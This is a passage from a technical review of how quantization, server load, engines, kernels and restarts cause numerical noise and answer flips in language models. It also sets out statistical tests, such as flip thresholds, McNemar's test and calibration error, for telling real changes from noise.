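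Noise can also change the probabilities without changing the labels, so a checker who tracks total variation or confidence will see noise that someone who only counts flips would miss. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and changed one setting at a time. Repeating a request under identical conditions always gave bit-identical outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 226,104 labels, and Khan and Tiwari likewise found no flips among 2,294 decisions in their small model. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, changing the batch size moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points.

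Server load matters most for small models. *Flide* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on multiple-choice questions with one client connected and then with 64. Load alone changed up to 3.2% of answers in one engine, vLLM, and up to 1.7% in another, SGLang. The 3.2% was for the model with 0.8 billion weights, while vLLM never changed more than 0.4% of answers for the model with 27 billion. *Flide* was presenting its own engine, which changed at most 0.2%, but its vLLM figures for the larger model are within the range that Blagojevich and Sunderland found.

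Compression can add noise. Some 8-bit methods use the whole batch to set the rounding scale for intermediate results, so one user's text affects how the model rounds the results for another's. Kasa and colleagues found that this changed about 3.7% of labels at a batch size of 256 in the most sensitive type of classifier they tested, and that fixing the scale in advance removed the effect. Patodiya's cached runs show a similar pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that the share of tasks that diverged rose from 37.4% at 16 bits to 82.5% at 4 bits. So a noise floor measured on the reference model may be too low for the compressed one.

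Kasa and colleagues found a much larger effect from padding, which engines often add to bring short texts to a common length. Some older models number their tokens from the start of the padding, and changing the padding changed 20.1% of labels in classifiers of this kind. This isn't really rounding noise, because the model received a different input. Changing the padding changed none of 29,463 labels in a Qwen3 classifier, which uses only the distances between tokens.

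### A noise floor for KL divergence

Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured the KL between runs of an unchanged model. They used Qwen3-8B to score 256 texts of 768 tokens each, with different kernels or with the model split across several GPUs. Whenever the order of the additions differed, the KL between two runs was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. Reruns with the same kernels were identical to the last bit. Batch size made almost no difference, unlike in the Thinking Machines experiment, probably because Lu and Ni's runs all used the same stored list of kernel choices.

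Divided by 768, the floor is 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token. For comparison, Lu and Ni quantized another model, Mistral-7B, and measured its KL on texts of 256 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Format | KL per text (nats) | KL per token (nats) | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 0.127 | 0.0005 | about 2 |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.473 | 0.0018 | 6 to 8 |
| 4-bit integers | 12.1 | 0.047 | 165 to 215 |

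The multiples are rough because the floor comes from a different model. They also exaggerate how far the effect of compression exceeds the noise, because flips grow only with the square root of KL, as the previous section explained. A KL 200 times the floor means about 14 times as many flips, and a KL twice the floor means 1.4 times as many. Felicio's conversion factors, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, would put Lu and Ni's floor at flips in between 0.2% and 1% of tokens. Blagojevich and Sunderland counted flips directly and found much the same range.

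### Restarts, engines and kernels against 8-bit and 4-bit copies

A typical quantization test runs the compressed model once in one engine and the original once in another, then attributes every difference to quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the other causes of difference separately. They tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion), which pick one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Each model answered the same 2,400 questions, 200 from each of 12 public tasks, in 13 configurations. These were the 16-bit original in three engines, four quantized copies, four restarts with identical settings, one rerun with larger batches and one with a different kernel.

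The kernel rerun tested a change that users could easily make by accident. For some layers, the transformers library uses one of three implementations, depending on which packages are installed, and the version in this study didn't report which one it used.

| What differed between the two runs | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| **Not quantization** | | |
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
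| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| **Quantization, within one engine** | | |
| 8-bit (Q8_0), llama.cpp | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| 8-bit (FP8), vLLM | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
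| 4-bit (Q4_K_M), llama.cpp | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), vLLM | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

For every 4-bit copy, compression changed clearly more answers than any other cause did. For the 8-bit copies, this was true in 29 of 32 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Q8_0, the milder of the two 8-bit formats.

Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing any quantization results, and two failed. They expected the FP8 copy to change no more answers than a restart of the 16-bit model, but for the 9B model it changed 51 and the restart changed none. They also expected a change of engine to change at least as many answers as 8-bit quantization, but it changed 6 to 8, compared with 21 and 51 for 8-bit quantization. Both predictions failed again on the 27B model, although the 16 answers changed by the move to llama.cpp and the 25 changed by Q8_0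 are too close to tell apart.

The other three predictions held. The 4-bit copies produced larger changes than any other cause, llama.cpp gave identical results after a restart, and the kernel change produced some flips but no more than the noisiest restart. The kernel prediction was easy to meet, because restarts produced anywhere from 0 to 20 flips on the 9B model.

Flips from different causes can cancel, so their counts don't add up. The FP8 copy of the 9B model differed from the 16-bit original on 51 answers when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the original ran in transformers, even though the engines then differed too. Subtracting the flips due to the engine from a total therefore doesn't isolate the effect of quantization, and a checker needs to run both models in the same engine.

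The sizes of these floors will probably differ on other set-ups. Both models belong to one family, and every run used the same type of small NVIDIA computer, whose kernels for FP8 and NVFP4 are new. The vLLM server handled 16 requests at a time, so batching could vary between its restarts, while llama.cpp took one question at a time. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a comparison of five engines by Pape and colleagues (2026), in which the choice of engine changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

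### A third restart

The floor for restarts showed no obvious pattern. It rose as the 9B model went from 16 to 8 to 4 bits (0, 5 and 20 flips), but for the 27B model the counts were 4, 0 and 22. One possible cause is that an engine may time several versions of a kernel when it starts and keep the fastest, as described in a vLLM bug report that Blagojevich and Sunderland cite. Two start-ups can then use different versions.

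If only two outcomes were possible, a third start would exactly match one of the first two. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's FP8 and NVFP4 copies a third time to check. On 12% of the questions, the third NVFP4 server's outputs matched neither of the earlier ones, which rules out this simple version of the explanation. The flip counts were also uneven:

| NVFP4 servers compared | Flips | Average total variation |
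|---|---|---|
| First and second | 22 | 0.0071 |
| First and third | 22 | 0.0075 |
| Second and third | 4 | 0.0014 |

The first server compiled its code from scratch and answered the full question sets. The other two reused the compiled code and answered only the 2,400 questions. Blagojevich and Sunderland couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

All three pairs had 1.2 to 1.3 flips per unit of total variation, close to the ratio Felicio found for compression. The ratio therefore can't show whether a given distance comes from compression or noise.

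Restarts changed which near-ties flipped but hardly affected the number of flips caused by quantization. The three NVFP4 servers changed 137, 139 and 137 answers relative to the 16-bit reference, and the three FP8 servers changed 33 each.

### Is 21 flips a real change?

The 9B model's Q8_0 copy changed 21 answers. This is a clear effect compared with restarting in llama.cpp, which changed none, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.54 to 1.29 percentage points. It would look like noise if compared with restarting the NVFP4 copy in vLLM, which changed 20 answers.

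Zero is the better floor here because the Q8_0 copy and its 16-bit reference both ran in llama.cpp, while the floor of 20 comes from a different engine and number format. However, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted only the 16-bit model in llama.cpp, and their vLLM results show that a quantized copy can be noisier than its original. A floor near zero is still plausible for Q8_0 because llama.cpp processed one question at a time, but restarting the Q8_0 copy once would have settled the question.

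The floor of 20 flips would apply to someone who doesn't know what is running, for instance behind an API. If the alarm went off at any count above 20, this copy would trigger it by a single answer. With a fresh set of 2,400 questions and the same underlying flip rate, the count would be 20 or lower nearly half the time, and the checker would miss the copy in those cases.

Restarts and mild compression both flip answers on questions where the reference model is unsure. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 9B model's Q8_0 copy changed 183 answers, all on questions where the reference model's confidence was below 0.7. Leaving those questions out to avoid flips from restarts would also remove the flips from mild compression.

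### Setting an alarm threshold from repeated runs

To set a threshold, the checker can store the answers from one run of the unchanged model, restart the server $k$ times, and count the flips against the stored answers each time. The largest count becomes the threshold, and a later run raises an alarm only if it exceeds that count. If nothing has changed, the later run is just one more restart, and any of the $k+1$ counts is equally likely to be the largest. This gives

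$$\text{false-alarm rate} \leq \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The false-alarm rate can be as high as 50% with one restart, 20% with four and 5% with 19. The same method works for total variation, KL or any other statistic.

For the 27B model's NVFP4 copy, a threshold based on a single restart could be too low or too high. A checker who compared the second and third servers would set it at 4 flips, and a server that started like the first would then produce 22 flips and a false alarm. A checker who compared the first and second servers would set it at 22 and miss any real change that affected fewer answers.

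A confidence interval around the single count doesn't include the variation between restarts. For the first and second servers, Blagojevich and Sunderland give an interval of 0.54 to 1.33% of answers. The 4 flips between the second and third servers are 0.17%, far below that range. The interval comes from resampling the questions, so it shows only how much the count depends on the questions asked. Adding more questions would narrow it but still leave out the variation between restarts.

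Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend repeating the run of each quantized copy more than once and reporting the largest difference between any two runs. This is better than one restart, but with three servers the checker has only two counts against a stored run, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to one in three. They say the next step for their study is to use five or more servers per copy.

The formula also assumes that the repeats vary in the same ways as the later run will. If the later run will use a busy server and newly compiled code, the repeats need to include both, because nineteen restarts in one quiet afternoon could give a threshold that is far too low.

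Checking only whether two versions of a model differ takes fewer restarts. The checker starts several servers of each version and uses the test from the first section, which divides the servers into two equal groups in every possible way and finds how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With three servers of each version, there are only 10 ways to divide the six, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however many questions the servers answer. With four of each, there are 35 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

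### Removing the noise

The alternative is to make the engine's outputs exactly repeatable. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the model, software and device are all fixed, a checker can rerun the model and test whether the outputs are identical. Across different engines and GPUs, the checker still needs a statistical test. A quantized copy's probabilities almost never match the original's exactly, so exact repetition can't measure the effect of compression, but it does remove the noise from the comparison.

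Kernels with a fixed order of addition slow the server down. In the Thinking Machines tests, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Lu and Ni measured 55% of normal speed with 32 requests at a time, while in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* the run took only 18% longer and all 350 outputs were identical. Not every model can use these kernels, and Qwen3.8-27B couldn't in that test. Outputs may also differ after a restart. According to the title of the vLLM bug report on start-up timing, they changed between restarts even with this mode switched on.

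For classifiers, Kasa and colleagues tried a remedy that needs less computation, which was to recompute only the low-margin predictions under one fixed setting. This caught all 44 flips in their held-out data and required recomputing 22% of the predictions.

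## Can accuracy on a reference set reveal a change?

Accuracy on a reference set can show that a compressed model has become worse, but it often fails to show that the model has changed. Compression turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts. Blagojevich and Sunderland put 31,275 questions to each of the two decision models described in the previous section. A 4-bit copy of the larger model got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong, so its accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points, or six questions. A checker who compares the models question by question can see all 866 changes and work out whether a small loss in accuracy is real.

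### How flips cancel

Let $W$ be the number of answers that got worse (right to wrong), $B$ the number that got better (wrong to right) and $N$ the number of questions. Then

$$\text{accuracy loss} = \frac{W-B}{N}, \qquad \text{share of answers changing correctness} = \frac{W+B}{N}$$

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the change in accuracy is the difference between the rate at which wrong answers become right and the rate at which right answers become wrong, while the flip rate is their sum. Neither figure changes if the compressed model swaps one wrong answer for another.

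Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) first showed, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, that a compressed language model can keep nearly the same accuracy while many of its answers change. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama-2 and Yi chat models with between 6 and 70 billion weights and tested the compressed models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit originals, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and changed nothing else, altered very few answers. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of changes on multiple-choice questions by 20 to 40%.

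The same thing happened with pruning. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of a model's last layers, the number of flips rose almost in a straight line while accuracy changed only modestly. Harder tasks produced more flips. On school mathematics problems, which take several steps of reasoning, 12 to 30% of answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 2 to 4% on trivia questions.

Perplexity, the other standard check on a compressed model, has the same weakness. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, and equals $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability of the text's tokens. If the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.4, its perplexity is 2.5. A compressed model that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has the same perplexity, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is still 0.4. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for every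 token of a Wikipedia text, and the changes looked like symmetric noise, which cancels in the average. They offer noise as an analogy and don't claim that compression really works that way.

If the reference model generated the text by sampling at a temperature of 1, the changes can't cancel completely, because the average log-probability under the compressed model is lower in expectation by exactly the KL divergence. They can cancel completely on text written by people.

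### How complete is the cancellation?

Blagojevich and Sunderland's full results suggest that cancellation is common but usually incomplete:

| Model | Copy | Got worse | Got better | Wrong to wrong | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 83 | 82 | 18 | 1 |
| 9B | 8-bit (FP8) | 193 | 129 | 52 | 64 |
| 9B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 527 | 413 | 168 | 114 |
| 9B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 769 | 472 | 185 | 297 |
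| 27B | 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 34 | 22 |
| 27B | 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 71 | 33 |
| 27B | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | 6 |
| 27B | 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 180 | 202 |

In all eight copies, more answers got worse than got better. The counts include some flips that compression didn't cause, because the original ran in a different engine from the copies. Changing the engine alone flipped about 70 answers on the 9B model and about 155 on the 27B model.

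Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found a similar pattern in reward models, which score responses so that developers can pick the better of two. They made 24 copies of six models at 4-bit precision and compared each copy's choices with the original's on 2,985 pairs of responses. In one copy, 60 choices went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points although 4% of the choices had changed. Shewale and colleagues highlight this example, which is the most extreme. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones in all 24 copies, in one case by 142 to 43.

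A change can also improve more answers than it worsens. In a larger model that judges responses by writing a verdict, 94 choices got worse and 96 got better. Khan and Tiwari removed eight layers from their small model and tested it on 800 public exam questions, where 53 answers got worse and 57 got better. The original model's accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had little to lose.

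Changes in individual responses can also cancel out in scores other than accuracy. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores stayed the same.

### Why wrong answers become right

This balance is puzzling at first, because random damage to a good model should make many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The model has more right answers to begin with, and on a question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

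This happens because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B had an average probability margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Answers with small margins change more easily, so a 4-bit copy changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

When a wrong answer changes, it usually changes to the runner-up, which is often the right answer. In the 4-bit Q4_K_M copy of the 27B decision model, for example, 436 of the original's roughly 26,180 right answers (1.7%) became wrong, while 564 of its roughly 5,100 wrong answers (11.1%) changed. Of those 564, 430 (76%) became right. Chance alone would give one in three with four options, though the rate would be higher for the tasks that had only two.

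When a model gives the right answer and a wrong one nearly the same probability, the wrong one is about as likely to be slightly ahead as the right one. A disturbance that swaps them will therefore fix about as many answers as it breaks.

A short calculation shows when this stops working. Let $x$ be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong answer, so that $x$ is positive when the model is right. Suppose the share of questions per nat is $f_0 + f_1 x$ near $x = 0$, where $f_1$ is positive because a good model has more questions on the right side of the tie. If compression adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to $x$, then

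$$\frac{W+B}{N} \approx 0.8\, f_0\, \sigma, \qquad \frac{W-B}{N} \approx \frac{f_1 \sigma^2}{2}$$

The number of answers that change correctness grows in proportion to the noise, but the accuracy loss grows with the square of the noise. If $f_0 = 0.05$ and $f_1 = 0.02$, noise of 0.2 nats changes the correctness of 0.8% of answers and lowers accuracy by 0.04 points, while noise of 1 nat changes 4% and lowers accuracy by 1 point. Mild compression can therefore change many answers for each point of accuracy lost. Severe compression changes fewer per point because it also affects answers with larger margins, most of which were right.

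The counts above loosely follow the formula. On the 9B model, the NVFP4 copy had 29% more flips than the Q4_K_M copy but 2.6 times the net loss. The formula wouldn't predict that the 27B model's Q4_K_M copy would lose less accuracy than its 8-bit copies did, but those three losses are too small to rank reliably.

### Do margins shrink, shift or get noisier?

The calculation assumed that compression adds noise with no preferred direction. Three studies from 2026 describe what happens to margins in three different ways, and all of them fit into one equation. Let $m$ be the reference model's margin in log-probability and $m'$ the margin of the same answer after compression, so that a negative $m'$ means a flip. Then

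$$m' = a\,m + s + \text{noise}, \qquad P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\,m + s}{r}\right)$$

where $a$ is a slope, $s$ is a constant shift, $r$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability formula also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The next table gives the chance of a flip under each account. The noise of 1.3 nats and the shift of −0.43 come from Khan and Tiwari's measurements of 4-bit rounding, and the slope of 0.8 is invented.

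| Account | Values | Exact tie | Margin of 1 nat | Margin of 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | $a = 1$, $s = 0$ | 50% | 22% | 1% |
| Noise and shrinking | $a = 0.8$, $s = 0$ | 50% | 27% | 3% |
| Noise and a constant shift | $a = 1$, $s = -0.43$ | 63% | 33% | 2% |

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in August 2026 that quantization shrinks margins, with a slope usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, their fitted line predicted the flip rates of 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. But shrinking can't flip an answer by itself. If a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4, the same answer still ranks first, and this holds for any positive slope. Shrinking only makes it easier for a shift or noise to flip the answer.

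In Khan and Tiwari's pruning experiments, removing eight of the model's 28 layers reduced the slope to 0.11, so margins shrank to about a ninth of their size, but only 2.4% of answers changed. The fitted line had predicted 11.6%.

*HiFA4* (2026) also found smaller margins (gaps between the top two logits) after 4-bit quantization of a model's attention calculations. It looked only at questions that the original and both quantized versions answered correctly, so accuracy on those questions was 100% for all three even though the margins fell. Either shrinking or a constant shift could explain the smaller margins.

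Shewale and colleagues instead model compression as random noise only. They measured the noise on half of their pairs and used it in a formula to predict flips on the other half. Between 89% and 100% of flips occurred where the margin was smaller than twice the noise. However, the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 tests of reward models, typically by 20 to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues have no explanation for the excess. It also failed for some models that judge by writing a verdict, including one for which it predicted that 23.6% of choices would flip and 37.6% did. They found that margins shrank, but including this in the formula didn't improve its predictions on new pairs.

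Studies of very different systems also support the noise account near ties. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two language models that fill in several tokens at once. When the margin was below 0.1, 4-bit quantization flipped 47% of tokens in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected from noise with no preferred direction. At other margins, a fitted bell curve matched the two models' flip rates to within 0.1 and 0.8 points on average. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the same account to AI agents that call software tools. Noise should mostly promote answers that were already a close second, and nearly all the agents' errors after quantization were of kinds that the unquantized agents had also made.

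Khan and Tiwari found that rounding their model's weights shifted margins by a constant amount at each bit width. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so margins hardly shrank. The shift grew from −0.02 nats at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise grew too. The fit predicted the flip rate on new questions to within 1.3 points at every bit width. The fit failed when they removed layers. Removing four layers lowered margins by 1.31 nats on average, which should have flipped 7.6% of answers, but only 0.4% flipped. The small margins probably moved much less than the average.

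The noise alone may cause the shift. Khan and Tiwari's questions often have several options, and they measure the margin after compression against whichever rival answer scores highest at that point. If three rivals are tied and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the best of the three rises by 0.85 nats on average, so the top answer's margin falls even though the noise has no direction. A reward model compares only two responses, so this effect can't arise there. Khan and Tiwari did not test this explanation, and their evidence comes from one small model and mostly synthetic questions.

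In all three accounts, flips occur at small margins, and this is well established. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, the original model's margin separated answers that flipped from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.99, even for the kinds of pruning where the fitted line failed. Predicting the number of flips is harder, and Shewale and colleagues got better predictions on similar data by measuring the flip rate on a sample.

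The number of flips on a reference set therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties the set contains. Only 4% of the questions resembling Khan and Tiwari's training data had margins below 1 nat, compared with 59% of the public exam questions. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of answers on the familiar questions and 21.4% on the exam questions. A reference set of easy questions can make a compressed model look almost identical to its original.

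### Is the loss in accuracy real?

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar described a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same subjects. Applied to compressed models, it uses only the questions where exactly one of the two models is right. If compression has not affected accuracy, each of these is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The checker asks whether $W$ losses in $W + B$ tosses is more than a fair coin would plausibly give. With more than a few dozen such questions, a normal approximation works well:

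$$z = \frac{W-B}{\sqrt{W+B}}, \qquad \text{standard error of the accuracy loss} = \frac{\sqrt{W+B}}{N}$$

The standard error is exact when there is no true loss and very nearly right when the loss is small.

For the 27B model's Q4_K_M copy, $W = 436$ and $B = 430$, so $z = 6/\sqrt{866} = 0.2$. A fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided towards losses about 42% of the time, so there is no detectable loss. The standard error is 0.09 points, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.17 points to a loss of 0.20. The copy may have lost a little accuracy, but a loss of half a point is very unlikely.

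For the 9B model's Q4_K_M copy, $W = 527$ and $B = 413$, so $z = 114/\sqrt{940} = 3.7$. A fair coin would give a $z$ at least this high about once in 10,000 attempts. Accuracy fell by 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.10 points, so the loss is clearly real.

The total number of flips would not have separated these two copies, since one had 1,000 and the other 1,108. Nor would a comparison of the two accuracy figures without the individual answers. If each model had answered its own separate set of 31,275 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

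$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.822 \times 0.178}{31{,}275}} = 0.31 \text{ points}$$

where 0.822 is the 9B model's accuracy. The loss of 0.36 points would then give $z = 1.2$, too little to count as evidence. Pairing the answers removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

### How many questions does it take?

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the power of the paired test. To detect a true accuracy loss of $\delta$ when a share $p$ of answers changes correctness, their formula requires

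$$N \approx \frac{p\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for a power of 80% or 1.645 for 95%. In an unpaired test, $2A(1-A)$ replaces $p$, where $A$ is the model's accuracy. For a loss of one percentage point, this gives:

| Test | Questions for 80% power | Questions for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, 3% of answers change correctness | 1,900 | 3,200 |
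| Paired, 10% of answers change correctness | 6,200 | 10,800 |
| Unpaired, accuracy 80% | 19,800 per model | 34,600 per model |
| Unpaired, accuracy 50% | 30,900 per model | 54,100 per model |

More flips make the same loss harder to detect. If accuracy falls by one point and 3% of answers change, 2% got worse and 1% got better, a ratio of two to one. If 10% change, 5.5% got worse and 4.5% got better, which is much closer to the even split expected by chance.

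Small benchmarks can detect only large losses in accuracy. Patodiya tested Ollama's model files on 164 programming problems. If 10% of answers changed, a paired test on that many problems would need a true loss of about 6 percentage points to have 80% power. The benchmark was large enough for Patodiya's purpose because the broken files had lost nearly all their accuracy.

Many benchmark questions don't help detect a change because both models always get them right or always get them wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those questions cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 86% of the correctness changes caused by 4-bit quantization and 89% of those caused by storing the attention cache in 8 bits. Dropping them could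 bias the test slightly, because a question the model always gets right can only contribute a loss and one it always gets wrong can only contribute a gain.

### McNemar's test on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon also tried the test on 13 compressed copies of four models. Most of the copies answered 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They used one test on all the questions pooled, a second for a large drop on any single benchmark, and a third, Fisher's method, that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They reported a loss if any of the three tests gave a p-value below 5%.

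In simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks and 10% of answers changing correctness at random, each test raised a false alarm in about 5% of runs or fewer. Reporting a loss whenever any of the three tests detects one is less strict, and the theory guarantees only that this rule's false-alarm rate stays below 15%.

To get evidence from a real model, they ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B four more times, once with identical settings and once each with a different engine, number of GPUs and type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed correctness, but none of the tests showed a loss of accuracy. In the identical rerun, 163 answers got worse and 168 got better. This is encouraging because numerical noise changes answers in both directions, and the test is designed not to count balanced changes as a loss. But four runs without a false alarm would be quite likely even if the true false-alarm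 rate were 20%, so most of the support for the 5% figure comes from the simulation.

The test found a clear loss in every 4-bit copy, but the largest loss came from a software fault. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B lost 39 points when run in the vLLM engine, where 9,383 answers got worse and 1,380 got better. A spot check in another engine showed a much smaller drop.

Results for the 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B show the difference between changing and getting worse:

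| Copy | Got worse | Got better | Changed correctness | Accuracy loss | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations in 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Attention cache and attention in 8-bit floating point | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The two copies changed almost the same number of answers, but only the second lost accuracy. A rule that raises an alarm when more than 5% of answers change correctness would flag both. Kübler and colleagues count the alarm on the first copy as a probable false positive. The alarm is false if the checker wants to know whether the model got worse, but the copy had changed about three times as much as the noisiest rerun.

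Fixed thresholds also missed real losses. An 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight model lost 0.61 points of accuracy, with a p-value of 0.00001, although only 4.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. It would pass both the 5% rule and a rule that allows losses of up to 2 points. Kübler and colleagues took both rules from figures Dutta and colleagues had used to describe their results.

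The headline claim that the test can detect losses as small as 0.3 points has weaker support. It rests on another 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight model, in which 453 answers got worse and 395 got better. The pooled p-value is 0.025, and Fisher's method gives 0.076. With 13 copies and three tests each, one result like this could easily be chance. The same doubt applies to a milder 8-bit copy of the smaller model, which lost only 0.11 points overall. It passed the pooled test but failed the other two, largely because of one benchmark where 17 answers got worse and 4 got better.

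Shewale and colleagues applied a two-sided McNemar test to their reward models. Of the 24 four-bit copies, 19 showed a significant loss of accuracy at the 5% level, and 15 still did after a correction for the number of tests. So even with 2,985 pairs, a paired accuracy test could detect most of these copies. The five with no significant loss before the correction had still changed between 1.1% and 4.0% of their choices.

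Repeated runs of the unchanged model give a threshold for flips, as the previous section described. Kübler and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a test should rely on accuracy because there is no principled way to say how many flips an unchanged model should produce. The accuracy test and the flip test measure different things, and both can use the same paired record.

### Counting the answers both models get right

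*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different summary, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If two models each score 60%, their correctness agreement can range from 20%, if each model is right on every question the other gets wrong, to 60%, if they get exactly the same questions right.

The agreement is hard to interpret without the two models' accuracies, because it can be low when both models are simply weak. Subtracting the agreement from the reference model's accuracy gives the share of answers that got worse, and subtracting it from the compressed model's accuracy gives the share that got better.

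Rababah and colleagues' headline result is that Mistral-7B and its 6-bit copy had a correctness agreement of 68.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from which they conclude that 31.8% of the answers flipped. But 68.2% is the share of questions both models got right, so the other 31.8% includes questions both got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. In total, 15.4% changed correctness, about half the reported figure.

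Even 15.4% is probably too high to attribute to compression. The copies of Mistral-7B with 3 to 8 bits all scored between 69.4% and 71.2%, so nearly all of the loss appeared at 8 bits and further rounding added little. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, the same 8-bit format changed only about 1% of answers. On Winogrande, a set of two-option questions, Rababah and colleagues' originals and 8-bit copies agreed little more often than two models guessing independently would. Most likely, they ran the originals with different software, prompts or scoring than the copies. If so, correctness agreement mostly measured that difference.

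## Does calibration error reveal a change?

Calibration error is an unreliable sign that compression has changed a model. It measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so it compares the model with the correct answers, not with the reference model. Quantizing a model to 4 bits raises calibration error more often than it lowers it, but in one recent test the error fell while 3.2% of the answers changed.

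### How ECE and the Brier score work

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and so on. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the checker sorts $N$ answers into $B$ groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

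where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so ECE is 0.05.

The usual choice is 15 groups of equal width, according to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. A confident model then puts most of its answers in the top few groups and leaves the others nearly empty. The equal-count variant gives every group $N/B$ answers, so ECE becomes a plain average of the gaps:

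$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{equal-count}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

A related measure, adaptive calibration error, repeats this for every possible answer and not only the model's top one.

The Brier score needs no groups. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability the model gives to option $k$ of question $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Then

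$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\,(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.14 when the first option is right and 1.14 when the second is.

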